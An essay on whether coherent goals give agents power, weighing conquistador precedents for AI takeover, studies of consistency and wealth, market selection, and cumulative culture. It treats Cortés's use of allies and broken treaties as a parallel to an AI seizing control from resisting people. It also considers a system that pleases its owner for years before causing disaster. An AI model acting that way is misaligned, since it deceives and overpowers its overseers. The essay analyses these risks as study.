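The Spanish conquests in the Americas did need plans. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, uses them to argue that a group can take over without first being stronger than everyone else combined. The post opens with a warning that Kokotajlo is not a historian and that a few historical cases prove nothing about AI. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo reported having read more history and keeping the same overall opinion.

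Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with a few hundred men and without the support of his superior, the governor of Cuba. The governor sent a larger force under Pánfilo de Narváez to arrest him. Cortés left the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, defeated Narváez and recruited most of his men. The Spaniards later had to fight their way out of the capital at night, with heavy losses, and took shelter in Tlaxcala, a city that was already considering rebellion against the Aztecs. By the final assault in May 1521, according to Kokotajlo's post, Cortés had about 1,000 Spanish troops and 80,000 to 200,000 native allies. After winning, the Spaniards broke their treaties with these allies and took control of the whole region.

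Francisco Pizarro entered Inca territory in 1532 with 168 soldiers and captured the emperor, Atahualpa, within months. Spain kept Peru even though the conquerors then fought each other. Pizarro fell out with his partner, Diego de Almagro. Pizarro's brother had Almagro executed in 1538, and Almagro's supporters murdered Pizarro three years later.

One objection is that Europeans won these wars because of disease. Smallpox spread through Mexico during the campaign, killed people on every side and wrecked the Aztec chain of command. Kokotajlo replied that disease gave Europeans no such help in Asia, where the Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque seized key ports around the Indian Ocean at about the same time. A critic responded that taking trading ports is different from conquering a civilisation, which seems right. It is hard to know whether Cortés would have won without the epidemic.

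Another problem with this example is that Spaniards made up about 1 per cent of the army that took Tenochtitlan. Their allies, including the Tlaxcalans, were fighting the Aztecs for their own reasons, and presumably not so that Spain could rule them. The Spaniards joined a war between much larger groups and ended up in control. This makes the conquest weaker evidence of what 1,000 soldiers can do, but we can learn more from it about coherence, since Cortés could use tens of thousands of people who did not share his aim.

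He also needed only limited coherence. He had to keep one aim for about two years and return to it after a disastrous retreat, which takes stability over time and a good deal of execution coherence. He did not have to treat people consistently, and breaking promises seems to have helped him. His side did not have to agree about who was in charge, as long as the quarrels did not stop the campaign.

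However, both men are famous because they succeeded, and a fair test would also include failed expeditions. Narváez led about 300 men inland in Florida in 1528, and four of them reached Mexico City eight years later.

### Side effects, small aims and campaigns

The Spaniards planned the siege of Tenochtitlan but not the smallpox epidemic that was part of the same conquest. The epidemic was a side effect that nobody was trying to cause, even on a small scale. People can cause harm as a side effect without being coherent about the harm itself, as long as they have enough power and keep doing whatever causes it.

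Climate change is the largest example. People burn fuel to heat their homes, travel and make things, and very few of them want a hotter planet. Almost every government joined the Paris Agreement of 2015, which aims to keep warming well below 2°C, yet global fossil fuel emissions were higher ten years later. People also harm their own interests in other ways. *Homo sapiens, industrialisation and the environmental mismatch hypothesis* describes how the destruction of wildlife has, in many places, made ecosystems less able to support food production and supply fresh water.

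Humans have used great power against their own aims by warming the planet, but this does not show that individual humans are inconsistent. A driver with perfectly consistent preferences may want a stable climate and still drive to work, because one car makes no noticeable difference. A society of utility maximisers could warm the planet if each cared mostly about their own affairs. Humanity as a group lacks one consistent set of aims, so it can change the climate much more easily than it can choose the climate it gets.

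The mammoths, the cattle and the concrete are also alike in that people wanted each piece of the result. A hunter meant to kill a particular mammoth, and a builder meant to put up a particular house. The total came from many small aims that happened to point the same way. People do need some execution coherence here, since a builder has to finish the house and a farmer has to look after a herd for years. But the aims can be local and short-lived, and the people are replaceable. If one hunter lost interest, another would soon be hungry enough to hunt. Random errors in individual choices would mostly cancel out in such a total.

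A deliberate campaign requires more consistency, because somebody has to keep pursuing the same aim throughout, even when the campaign goes badly or opponents adapt. People probably wiped out the mammoths with spears, without meaning to. Eradicating smallpox on purpose, by contrast, took an intensified World Health Organization programme that began in 1967, sent vaccinators to trace outbreaks across dozens of countries, and did not end in a declaration of success until 1980.

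Military campaigns account for little of the mass that people have added to the planet or removed from it, but they are the closest human parallel to an AI that takes control from people who are trying to stop it. Even in a campaign, not everyone has to be equally coherent. Cortés needed a lasting aim, but most of the people who fought beside him needed only a reason to attack Tenochtitlan that year. The campaign also relied on ships, weapons and farming methods, all products of cumulative culture.

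## Do more consistent people gain more wealth and power?

We can't tell from Cortés alone whether coherence usually helps people gain power. Comparing many ordinary people is a better test. If coherence matters much for power, more coherent people should on average have more money and higher rank. Most of the evidence is about money, which is only one kind of power but is easy to measure.

### Consistent choices and household wealth

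The best evidence that consistent people do better comes from the Netherlands. In *Who Is (More) Rational?*, Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2013) had 1,182 adults make 25 decisions each. The adults came from an online panel that represents the country's Dutch-speaking population. In each decision, a participant divided points between two accounts, knowing that the computer would pay out only one, with equal chances for each. The terms changed every time. One decision might offer up to 80 points in the first account, up to 40 in the second, or a mixture such as 40 and 20. At the end, the computer picked one of the 25 decisions and paid 25 euro cents for each point in the chosen account.

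No answer is right for everyone. A cautious person can hold the same number of points in both accounts and know exactly what they will get, while a gambler can put everything into whichever account is cheaper. Choi and colleagues tested only whether a single utility function could explain all of a person's answers. They scored this consistency with Afriat's index, where 1 is perfect, and the average was 0.88. People with higher incomes and more education scored higher, and younger people scored higher than older ones.

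Panel members also report their savings, property and debts every year. The main analysis covered 517 households and used the score of the person who handled each household's finances. Among households with similar income, education, occupation and family structure, those with a score one standard deviation higher (roughly the gap between an average person and someone more consistent than five-sixths of the population) had about 18 per cent more wealth. The figure ranged from 15 to 19 per cent across different versions of the analysis.

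The consistency score might reflect something else that makes people rich. When Choi and colleagues added past income, tolerance for risk, conscientiousness and expected lifespan to the analysis, the link between consistency and wealth hardly changed. It weakened somewhat when they added a three-question test of whether people stop to check an answer that feels right. Each extra correct answer on that test went with about 12 per cent more wealth, although this estimate was less certain. Some of the advantage may therefore come from being good at reasoning, but the test did not account for all of the link.

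Part of the extra wealth seems to be in housing. People who scored one standard deviation higher for consistency were about five percentage points more likely to own a home, and the Dutch tax system favours homeowners. So consistent people may owe some of their advantage to one or two large decisions rather than to avoiding thousands of small contradictions.

Consistency explains only a little of the difference in wealth between households. Eighteen per cent of the median wealth of €93,000 is about €17,000, but a household at the 75th percentile had more than 20 times as much wealth as one at the 25th. Wealth may also make people more consistent, since people with savings get more practice at dividing money between accounts.

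It is unclear exactly what trait the score measures. Someone who put every point into the first account, however expensive it was, would score a perfect 1 despite wasting money. Choi and colleagues built a stricter score that penalises this, but it added no information about wealth. Another experiment had estimated how often each of 624 of the participants chose at random. Those who chose less randomly were also richer, by about 17 per cent per standard deviation, though the estimate was again uncertain. Yet the correlation between the two measures was only 0.18, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. If both measure consistency, people who are consistent in one set of gambles can apparently be erratic in another.

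### Does inconsistency cost anything?

Many psychologists and economists have assumed that inconsistency must cost people money. In *How Bad Is Incoherence?*, Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig searched for studies that had tested this. They found 107 articles on money pumps and related ideas, and none showed a real person being repeatedly exploited because of circular preferences.

They also looked through 1,036 articles on preference reversals. Only four tested whether reversals cost people money, by having someone trade against them. In one, the share of people who reversed their preferences fell from 33 per cent to less than 5 per cent after nine rounds of trading. In another, a group with no limit on trades went from 55 reversals to one after three trades. In a third, people reversed about as often as before but lost 39 per cent less each time. So reversals can cost people money, but people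 seem to learn quickly once they notice the loss.

Arkes and colleagues asked about 1,000 researchers for cases in which incoherence had made people poorer, less healthy or less accurate. The researchers suggested ten studies, but only one seemed to deserve a closer look. In that study, people placed hypothetical bets as if two events were more likely to happen together than one of them was to happen at all.

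As Arkes and colleagues admit, a lack of evidence that inconsistency harms people is not evidence that it is harmless. In most of the studies, researchers never looked for harm, perhaps because they thought it was obvious. The Dutch study did compare consistency with wealth and found what at least looks like harm, so it should count for more than many studies that measured only inconsistency.

Another objection is that sensible behaviour can look inconsistent. Arkes and colleagues borrow an example from the economist Amartya Sen. A polite dinner guest leaves the last apple in the bowl, but takes an apple when there are two. Adding a second apple seems to reverse his preference between having an apple and having nothing, but he is following the same rule both times, which is never to take the last one. If he took an apple in both cases, his choices would look more consistent, but he would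 be ruder.

Consistent beliefs do not guarantee good decisions either. For *Consistent Bayesians Are No More Accurate Than Non-Bayesians*, Berg, Biele and Gigerenzer (2016) asked academics, nearly all of them economists, about a screening test for prostate cancer. Some gave estimates that followed the rules of probability perfectly, but these were no closer to the medical evidence than the other estimates, and the most consistent economist had the least accurate beliefs.

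Berg, Eckel and Johnson (2010) claim in *Inconsistency Pays?* that inconsistent people earn more. They gave 881 Canadians 40 choices between a smaller sum soon and a larger sum later, and 32 choices between gambles. They counted people as time-inconsistent if their willingness to wait a month, or a year, depended on when the wait began, and 758 people met this definition. They then added up the expected value of each person's choices. The time-inconsistent people averaged $213 more than the consistent ones, and the gap between the highest and lowest totals was $1,159. People whose choices between gambles did not fit expected utility averaged $112 more than those whose choices did.

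The larger gap arose mostly because the consistent people were impatient. One set of questions offered a choice between $65 today and a larger sum, up to about $76, in a month. Another set delayed both payments by a year. Of the 302 people who answered both sets identically, 36 per cent took the $65 every time. Of the 579 who answered them differently, 43 per cent chose to wait every time in the second set. The calculation valued future money almost as highly as money today, so people who refused to wait a month for an extra $11 did badly even if they were consistent.

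Berg and colleagues show that the advantage remains after adjusting for risk-taking, household income and many other differences, though it falls by about half for the choices between gambles. But they do not adjust for patience, which is close to what the total measures. Someone who was patient and consistent would have had a higher total than nearly everyone. Their result is better evidence that following a bad policy consistently can be worse than following a mixed one.

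The same kind of inconsistency may do more harm over a working life. In *Inconsistent Retirement Timing*, Merkle, Schreiber and Weber ran an online experiment with more than 2,000 people and found that those with inconsistent time preferences had retired 1.75 years earlier on average. Among people still working, the planned retirement age fell as they got older, and it fell about twice as fast for those with inconsistent preferences. Retiring early is not a failure for someone who wants to, but this pattern suggests that many of the inconsistent had once intended to work longer and gave in as retirement came closer.

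### Persistence

Carrying out a plan seems to matter more than having orderly preferences. In *A gradient of childhood self-control predicts health, wealth, and public safety*, Moffitt, Arseneault and colleagues (2011) followed 1,000 children in Dunedin, New Zealand, from birth to age 32. As adults, those who had shown more self-control in childhood were healthier, less dependent on drugs and alcohol, more financially secure, and less likely to have a criminal record. According to a fact sheet from Duke University (2011), this held regardless of the child's IQ or the family's social class. *The Dunedin Multidisciplinary Health and Development Study*, an overview of the project's first 40 years, ranks self-control above both IQ and social class as a predictor of how adults fare.

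Self-control differs somewhat from coherence. *Childhood Self-Control and Unemployment Throughout the Life Span* explains that researchers often measure self-control by asking observers how well a child pays attention, persists with tasks and holds back inappropriate behaviour. Persisting with tasks is clearly a form of execution coherence. But an adult usually sets the task and decides what is inappropriate, so a child who determinedly pursues her own aims could score badly. In a commentary on the Dunedin results, the psychologist Angela Duckworth (2011) describes self-control in a way that is closer to coherence, as the ability to do "what we want to want".

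Duckworth is better known for grit, which combines perseverance with keeping the same interests for years. These correspond fairly closely to execution coherence and stability over time, respectively, so research on grit is a rare chance to compare them. *Much ado about grit* (2017), by Marcus Credé, Michael Tynan and Peter Harms, pooled earlier studies and found that grit was very strongly correlated with conscientiousness, a personality trait that psychologists had been measuring for decades. This casts doubt on whether grit is anything new. The review also concluded that training people to be grittier might do little for their performance.

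But perseverance, considered separately, predicted success significantly better than consistency of interests did, and it helped to explain academic performance even after allowing for conscientiousness. Iowa State University (2016), where Credé works, reported that perseverance also predicted high school grades better than the overall grit score did, so adding the questions about stable interests made the prediction worse.

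Grades may exaggerate this difference. A school chooses the subjects and sets the exams, so a pupil can do well without knowing what she wants to do in ten years. Someone building a company or a political movement has to choose more of their own goals, and losing interest after two years would presumably set them back more. But in many jobs, as in school, someone else decides what needs doing. An employee who does the work the firm assigns can be very useful to it even if she privately changes her career plans every year.

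### Does power make people more coherent?

There is less evidence about power itself. In *People with disagreeable personalities*, Cameron Anderson and colleagues (2020) measured students' personalities and asked more than a decade later how much power they had at work, mainly to find out whether selfish and manipulative people get ahead. These people did not, because treating colleagues badly offset what they gained by intimidating others. Extraverts did rise higher, but a person can be sociable and assertive while having many conflicting aims, so this advantage has little to do with any of the four kinds of coherence.

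Even if powerful people were more coherent, power might be the cause. In *Power and Goal Pursuit*, Ana Guinote (2007) made some participants feel powerful and others powerless, then gave them decisions and problems. Those who felt powerful chose a course of action faster, started on it sooner and persisted longer when it became difficult. *The Power to Be Me*, by Michael Kraus, Serena Chen and Dacher Keltner (2011), found that people with more power described themselves more consistently across social settings.

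This makes sense, because a junior employee has to be deferential with the boss, cheerful with customers and frank with friends, while the boss can behave much the same with everyone. Powerful people also face fewer interruptions from other people's demands. We may learn little from these experiments about presidents or chief executives, because they created only a brief sense of power and psychologists have had trouble replicating many similar experiments. But they are a good reason not to assume that single-minded leaders gained power because they were single-minded.

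### Becoming capable and becoming coherent

One argument in online debates about AI is that people do very different things to gain more ability to act in the world than to become more coherent. To gain ability, they earn money, study useful subjects and make friends with powerful people. To become more coherent, they may go for long walks to think about what they have really wanted over the years, try unfamiliar ways of living, or take psychedelic drugs. If these activities have so little in common, then training an AI to be capable need not also make it coherent.

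Becoming coherent may even compete with becoming capable, because coherence requires people to understand and change themselves, while most abilities depend on knowing about the world, and nobody has unlimited time for both. Someone can spend a lifetime trying to resolve their inner conflicts and achieve little else. The argument's supporters present it as an analogy rather than a proof. It concerns a demanding kind of coherence, in which a mind's aims fit together in every part of life.

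The direct reply is that coherence should instead be judged by whether people avoid acting in ways that get them less of everything they want. People can want many different things and still meet this standard. Effective people are mostly coherent in this sense most of the time, especially when they pursue something well defined such as making money. A founder may be confused about love, religion and whether to have children, but still avoid signing two contracts that can't both be fulfilled. Chess is an even simpler case, because a good player can spend four hours trying only to win, even if they are as muddled as anyone else outside the game.

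Others have pointed out that ambitious people do work on their inner lives. Many start-up founders in San Francisco meditate, for example. It may be that they do this because they already have the means to, and that people who start with self-exploration seldom become powerful as a result. This would fit the experiments in which power came first. But some efforts to become more coherent are too ordinary for people to notice. Someone who keeps lying in bed feeling miserable about the world helps neither the world nor themselves, and getting over this habit would be useful for almost any aim.

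The evidence mostly supports the reply, at least where it concerns finishing projects. Self-control and perseverance are the forms of coherence with the best record of predicting success, and both involve carrying things through. Choice consistency is modestly linked to wealth, but that finding rests mainly on one study. Keeping the same interests for years seems to add little, and behaving the same way in every setting may be more a result of power than a cause. None of these studies found that the most coherent people were vastly richer or more powerful than everyone else. But they compared people only with other people, so they don't show how much an agent would gain by being far more coherent than any human.

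## Does competition punish inconsistency?

A household can make inconsistent choices for decades because its wages keep arriving, but firms and professional traders that keep making bad deals run out of money and lose their business to rivals. Some economists conclude that whoever survives in a competitive market will behave consistently, however inconsistent people are in general. If they are right, the same should apply to AI systems, which companies compete to sell. Competition would then push AI systems past human levels of coherence, so it would matter less whether those levels are enough to make an AI dangerous.

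### The selection argument

The economist Milton Friedman gave a well-known version of the argument in 1953. He argued that speculators who drive prices away from their proper level must, on average, buy high and sell low, so they lose money to people who do the opposite.

*Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (Alchian, 1950) had already applied the idea to firms. Alchian imagines thousands of travellers leaving Chicago by roads they pick at random, when only one road has any petrol stations. Soon only the travellers on that road are still moving, and an onlooker might call them far-sighted. Similarly, if wages rise and no firm changes how many people it employs, the firms that already used less labour will have lower costs and a better chance of surviving. The average firm will then use less labour, as if firms had responded sensibly to the higher wages.

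This argument proves less than it may seem to. A firm needs a profit to survive, but not the largest possible profit, and it only has to do better than its actual rivals. If all the firms in a trade are inconsistent, competition will favour the least inconsistent, or perhaps just the ones whose inconsistencies happen to cost little.

Survival is also weak evidence of good judgement. Alchian borrows an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss a coin once a second, eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the winner of the first toss loses the lead. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing, and one player in each would have led the whole time by luck.

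Later theorists found that irrational traders can sometimes do well. In 1990 Bradford De Long and three colleagues showed that overoptimistic traders can earn more on average than rational ones. Their erratic trading makes an asset risky, which puts off cautious investors, and the overoptimistic traders collect the reward for holding it. In 2006 Lawrence Blume and David Easley reached a result closer to Friedman's. They showed that in markets where people can insure against every contingency, the traders with the most accurate beliefs end up with the wealth if all traders are equally patient, but that this can fail in other markets.

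The condition about patience matters because competition for wealth can reward thrift more than good judgement. An investor who earns 8 per cent a year and spends 7 per cent of her wealth grows richer by about 1 per cent a year. One who earns only 5 per cent but spends 2 per cent grows richer by about 3 per cent. After 50 years, his wealth has more than quadrupled, while hers has not doubled.

### Orderly markets without orderly traders

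A market can look rational even if competition has driven nobody out. Becker (1962) showed in *Irrational Behavior and Economic Theory* that spending limits alone can produce some of the patterns economists had attributed to rational shoppers. Suppose shoppers with $10 each divide it at random between bread and apples, spending half on bread on average. They buy an average of five loaves when bread is $1 a loaf, and two and a half when it is $2. Demand falls as the price rises, even though none of these shoppers has any preferences.

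The economist Israel Kirzner objected that Becker had not eliminated rationality. As Langlois (2009) recounts in *Irrational Behavior and Rational Addiction*, Kirzner's reason was that Becker's shoppers take prices as given. Somebody has to set and change those prices. According to Econlib, Kirzner argued that a market can reach equilibrium only if at least some people in it act purposefully.

Gode and Sunder (1993), in *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, went further and replaced the traders with programs that bid and offered at random. Ladley (2012), in *Zero intelligence in economics and finance*, describes the design. Each market had 12 traders. Each buyer had a value for a unit, each seller had a cost, and they traded whenever a bid met an offer. Some markets used business students, and others used programs that picked random whole-number prices between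 1 and 200 but never bid more than a unit's value or offered it below its cost. Both kinds of market achieved about 99 per cent of the possible gains from trade. Programs that could make losing trades did worse.

Gode and Sunder called the ban on losing trades a budget constraint and concluded that the market's rules, rather than the traders' intelligence, produced the efficiency. Gjerstad and Shachat argue in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency* that the ban is not a budget constraint. A real buyer can bring more money than a good is worth to her, and the market's organisers cannot know what it is worth to her. A rational trader turns down bad deals, so the programs had some rationality built in.

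Gjerstad and Shachat also found that prices in the random markets never settled down. Their standard deviation was 8.53, compared with 1.70 among people and 1.74 among programs that learned from earlier bids and offers. *Zero-Intelligence Trading without Resampling* dropped another assumption of the original model, that traders draw new random prices after each deal. Without these draws, avoiding losses was no longer enough to make the market efficient, and learning helped a great deal.

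The criticism seems right, but traders with no plan or memory can still allocate goods almost as well as business students, provided they refuse losing trades and the rules give them enough chances to trade. So we can infer little from a market's efficiency about whether its traders are coherent.

### Do traders learn to be consistent?

Experiments on people give the selection argument more support. Chu and Chu (1990), in *The Subsidence of Preference Reversals in Simplified and Marketlike Experimental Settings*, exploited people's preference reversals until the reversals stopped. Nobody in such an experiment goes out of business, so the change comes from people choosing differently rather than from inconsistent people being eliminated.

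People may not need to lose money to stop reversing their preferences, since reversals can also disappear if they watch a series of the bets played out before they decide. But the form of the question still matters in a market. Cox and Grether (1993), in *The Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, found fewer reversals when people made choices than when they set prices, both in markets and when deciding alone.

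Another test uses the endowment effect, the tendency to value something more because one owns it. If an experimenter hands out mugs and chocolate bars at random and then offers a swap, many people keep whichever they were given. In 2003 the economist John List reported that the most experienced dealers in a well-functioning market did not show this reluctance to trade.

People who never had the effect may be more likely to become dealers. To rule this out, List (2011), in *Does Market Experience Eliminate Market Anomalies?*, gave people market experience in an experiment instead of relying on those who had sought it out. The results supported the claim that experience alone can remove the effect.

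It is less clear what the experienced traders have learned. Engelmann and Hollard (2010), in *Reconsidering the Effect of Market Experience on the “Endowment Effect”*, distinguish uncertainty about which good one wants from uncertainty about trading itself, and conjecture that uncertainty about trading matters more. A novice may keep the mug because swapping with a stranger feels risky. If so, dealers have become comfortable with trading, but their preferences may be no more consistent than before. Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2007), in *Preference Reversals and Disparities*, discuss other anomalies that survive repeated trading, including one found among professional card dealers.

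### When competition protects the inconsistent

The money pump assumes that a trader can name terms and the victim has nowhere else to go. Laibson (2018), in *Behavioral Agents in General Equilibrium*, works through an example of what happens when she does. A woman has 3 portions of food for today, 2 for tomorrow and 1 for the day after. On any day, she counts enjoyment on later days at half its value. Today she therefore judges a plan by

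ln *c*₁ + ½(ln *c*₂ + ln *c*₃),

where *c*₁, *c*₂ and *c*₃ are the portions on each day and the logarithm means that each extra portion adds less. She gives the second and third days equal weight, and wrongly expects to do so tomorrow as well.

A lone trader offers her 2.91, 1.46 and 1.46 portions in exchange for her 3, 2 and 1. This is slightly less food in total, but she accepts because it is spread evenly over the last two days. The next day she values the third day half as much as the second, so she swaps her remaining 1.46 and 1.46 for 1.84 and 0.92. She ends up with 2.91, 1.84 and 0.92, less on every day than she started with.

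If many traders compete for her business, none of them can charge so much. She can exchange a portion on one day for a portion on another, so today she arranges to have 3, 1.5 and 1.5. Tomorrow she changes her mind and trades back to 3, 2 and 1, having lost nothing by being inconsistent.

Laibson and Yariv (2007) prove in *Safety in Markets* that this holds generally. In a competitive market, no consumer makes a series of trades that leaves her with strictly less than she began with. The proof assumes that her enjoyment on one day does not depend on what she consumed on another. *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency* points out that without this assumption, a consumer whose tastes change is in general open to a money pump. An earlier version of the Laibson and Yariv paper (2004) also considers markets where trading is costly. Money pumps become plausible there, but only against people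 who are wrong about their own future behaviour.

This is a problem for the selection argument because competition among sellers removes the losses that were supposed to drive inconsistent buyers out or teach them to be consistent. Her inconsistency can still hurt her. Suppose she starts with 2.5, 2 and 1.5 portions for the three days. Free trade at the same one-for-one prices leads her to 3, 2 and 1. The total is still six, but on each of the three days she would have preferred the original plan to the final one. No rival has gained at her expense, and she is no closer to bankruptcy.

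### Gyms, banks and lenders

Sellers can also profit from inconsistency for years without correcting it. In *Paying Not to Go to the Gym*, DellaVigna and Malmendier studied 7,752 members of three New England health clubs. Members who paid a flat fee of more than $70 a month went 4.3 times a month on average, so they paid over $17 a visit when a ten-visit pass cost $100. Over a typical membership, they paid the club $1,400, about $600 more than they would have paid using passes.

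Gym members expected to go 9.5 times a month but went about four times. Those who stopped going waited more than two full months on average before cancelling. Members on monthly contracts paid extra to be able to cancel at any time, but were 17 per cent more likely than annual members to stay beyond a year. DellaVigna and Malmendier think the most likely explanation is that members were overconfident, either about their future self-control or about how easily they would get things done. If so, this was a failure of execution coherence, made worse by members' failure to predict it.

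Laibson gives a reason why a competitor may fail to win these people over with a fairer contract. Suppose a bank account costs $100 a year to run, and half the customers pay $80 in fees they did not foresee. Competing banks will charge $60 for the account and make up the difference from the fees. Careful customers pay $60 and spend, say, $10 worth of effort avoiding the fees. An honest bank would have to charge $100. If it explains the hidden fees to a careless customer, she can learn to avoid them and stay where she is for $70, so the honest bank gains no business.

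Competition can return some of this money to customers as a group through cheap accounts, but it does not always protect them. Heidhues, Köszegi and Murooka, in *Deception and Consumer Protection in Competitive Markets*, describe a credit market in which lenders make no profit. Loans are cheap if the borrower repays early and expensive if she delays. A borrower who even slightly overestimates her self-control expects to repay early, borrows too much and then delays. A borrower who understood her own weakness would choose a contract that held her to a repayment schedule.

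These cases suggest that competition will reduce inconsistency when the same decision comes up often, people can see the results, and the stakes are large enough to make them change or drive them out. Somebody must also be able to profit by exploiting the mistake or by avoiding it. The gym meets most of these conditions, since members pay every month, the losses are large and the club profits. But members get much less clear feedback than a dealer who buys and sells every day with her own money. Heidhues and colleagues cite a field study in which people with overpriced memberships overestimated even how often they had gone in the past, and experience did little to improve their choice of contract. The gym also has a reason to keep the mistake going, because it profits from it.

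### Will buyers want coherent AI?

The critics of Sohl-Dickstein who think that useful work requires coherence also expect less coherent AI systems to lose to more coherent ones in the marketplace, and possibly even during training.

Training meets the conditions for selection better than most markets do. A developer can set a system an enormous number of tasks, score each attempt and adjust the system to score higher. But training selects only for what the score measures. A system that keeps abandoning long tasks will score badly, so training should favour execution coherence. If the developer scores each task separately, a system could pursue one aim in one task and a conflicting aim in another without lowering its score. Training would then put much less pressure on the system to be consistent across situations or stable over time.

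The market also punishes some kinds of inconsistency more than others. Customers will notice if a system leaves their work half done, but circular preferences between gambles will lose them little money unless somebody trades against the system. That could happen more often to an AI than to a shopper. If thousands of customers use copies of one system, anyone who finds a flaw in its choices can exploit it thousands of times, which gives the developer a strong reason to fix it. Even so, Alchian's point about rivals still applies. The winning system only has to be better than the others on sale, and a system that is far from supercoherent could be.

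Grace doubts that commercial pressure pushes AI as far as utility maximisation. People want goal-directed AI so they can give a system an objective and leave the strategy to it, but much weaker systems might be good enough for this. Grace imagines one built from a huge number of reflexes, such as "if body is in hallway, move North", that reliably tidies a house. It would not look for strange new ways to tidy the house, and nothing in it would push it to become more coherent.

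Even a system that tries to become more coherent might fail. Grace's example is an agent that prefers apples to bananas, likes bananas and oranges equally, and prefers oranges to pears and pears to apples. It notices a conflict about oranges and pears and decides to value them equally, but its preferences still form a cycle. Grace suspects that such failed repairs are rarer than successful ones, but is not sure.

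Buyers may also have a reason to avoid maximisers. If a powerful maximiser with slightly wrong goals tends to do great damage, a weaker one will presumably cause smaller surprises that customers will not want. Grace observes that employers often prefer staff who predictably follow rules to staff who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways. An AI working for Walmart might make plans and forecast demand without considering how to manipulate everyone's brains, because nobody designed it to do so.

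This reply depends on the same conditions as the argument it opposes. Buyers will reject an overzealous system if it often causes trouble, they can trace the trouble to the system, and they are the ones harmed. They have less reason to reject one that raises their profits by harming other people, and Grace accepts that the market will probably supply more agency than is good for society. Rare disasters are also a problem, because a system could please its owner for years before it had an opportunity to do something terrible, and those years of good feedback would mislead the owner.

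The predictable employee in Grace's example is also coherent. She applies the same rules whoever is watching and finishes what she starts, so she has more consistency across situations and more execution coherence than most people. She differs from a maximiser in that she will not do just anything to help the company. Customers who want AI systems like her would give developers a reason to avoid building maximisers, but also a reason to make their systems more coherent than most people.

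## How much of human power comes from accumulated culture?

The more consistent Dutch households were somewhat richer than similar, less consistent ones, but nearly all of them had running water, which nobody had in the Stone Age. What people can do varies much more between societies than within them. This supports the reply that human power belongs to societies, not to the individuals whose inconsistency psychologists have measured.

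Grace illustrates this by imagining Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, and Bob, an average person in the United States today. Alice might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob's power comes from intelligence, but mostly that of Alice and the people who lived between them, who preserved their discoveries by sharing them. Bob can also use banks and the internet to cooperate with far more people than Alice, who might attend an occasional meeting of several tribes.

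Human-level intelligence alone therefore gets a person "nearly nothing", in Grace's words, or perhaps a piece of rope after millions of lifetimes. Grace also thinks intelligence makes only a modest difference among people who share a culture. People with an IQ of 130 apparently earn very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than average. The extra money buys them more of what their society makes, but someone twice as clever as everyone else can't buy a phone twice as good.

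The example is more convincing about comfort than about power over other people, because Alice may well have had more influence over her tribe than Bob has over his country.

### Knowledge that nobody could work out alone

Grace's example fits a theory from anthropology. In *The cultural niche*, Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011) argue that, although people are cleverer than chimpanzees, no individual is clever enough to work out how to live in even one habitat. They reject the view, defended by John Tooby, Leda Cosmides and Steven Pinker, that people spread across the world mainly because they could improvise solutions to local problems. On that view, learning from others mostly saves people from having to work things out again.

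Their main example is King William Island, in the Canadian Arctic. To catch a seal there in winter, an Inuit hunter had to find a breathing hole in the ice, smell it to check that seals still used it, and probe its shape with a curved piece of antler. He then covered the hole with snow, left a bit of down over a small opening, and stood motionless, sometimes for hours, until the down moved. He also needed a harpoon with a detachable head, boots with waterproof stitching, and, because the island has no trees, a lamp that burned seal fat.

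Sir John Franklin's expedition reached King William Island in 1846 with a select crew, a large library and food for three years, but its two ships became trapped in the ice. All 129 men died, mostly of starvation and scurvy. Boyd points out in *Culture* that Inuit had raised children in the region for at least 700 years. The Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen spent two winters on the island from 1903. He sought out the local people, learned from them how to make skin clothing and hunt seals, and survived with his crew.

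The comparison is not quite fair to Franklin. Lead from tinned food may have weakened his men, and the land might not have fed 129 people in one place even if they had all been expert hunters. But similar things have happened to much smaller parties in milder places. In 1861 the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills were starving in the Australian outback and began eating bread made from nardoo, a fern that local people ate. They did not know how to prepare it properly, and eating it helped to kill them.

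People who use such techniques successfully may be unable to explain them. *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages* repeats an example from Joseph Henrich, whose book *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) sets out the theory at length. Bitter manioc, a root crop, contains cyanide, which people remove by long soaking and toasting. Small amounts do serious harm over the years but have no taste, so a cook who skipped a step would notice nothing wrong. Boyd and colleagues describe similar taboos in Fiji that stop pregnant and breastfeeding women from eating fish that are likely to be toxic. The women follow the same taboos but give very different reasons for them.

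Children seem well suited to learning in this way. When an adult opens a puzzle box using some unnecessary steps, children copy every step, while chimpanzees mostly leave the unnecessary ones out. The chimpanzees are more efficient, but the same habit would be dangerous in cooking, because skipping a step whose purpose isn't clear can leave some foods poisonous.

But copying does not automatically make a population better off. Boyd and colleagues describe models in which some people learn for themselves and others copy. While copiers are rare, they get good information without the effort of finding it. As copiers become more common, they more often copy each other, so their information is more likely to be out of date or to come from a different environment. Copying spreads until copiers do no better than people who learn for themselves, and the population is then no better adapted than if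 nobody copied. Culture helps only if it also leads people to produce more useful knowledge, for example by preserving small improvements. Someone who inherits a good bow can adjust its thickness, which is much easier than inventing a bow.

### Losing knowledge

If people depend on inherited knowledge, they should become less capable when they lose it. This seems to have happened to the Polar Inuit of north-west Greenland. An epidemic in the 1820s apparently killed many of the older people who knew how to make tools, and custom required the survivors to bury the dead with their possessions. Two explorers who wintered with the group, in 1853 and 1861, reported that they had no kayaks, bows or fishing spears. Without these, the Polar Inuit could not hunt caribou. They remembered the tools but could not make them. About 1862, Inuit from Baffin Island brought the tools back. The Polar Inuit adopted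 them immediately, and their shrinking population began to grow.

Tasmania is the more famous case, and Yong (2013), in *United We Improve*, calls it the classic example. In 2004 Henrich proposed that Tasmanians lost complex tools after the sea cut them off from mainland Australia because too few people remained to keep the knowledge going. In his model, everyone tries to copy the most skilled person. Most do worse than that person, but a few do better by luck or insight, and a larger population is more likely to include someone who does much better. The average level of skill, *z*, changes in each generation by

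Δ*z* = −*α* + *β*(0.577 + ln *N*),

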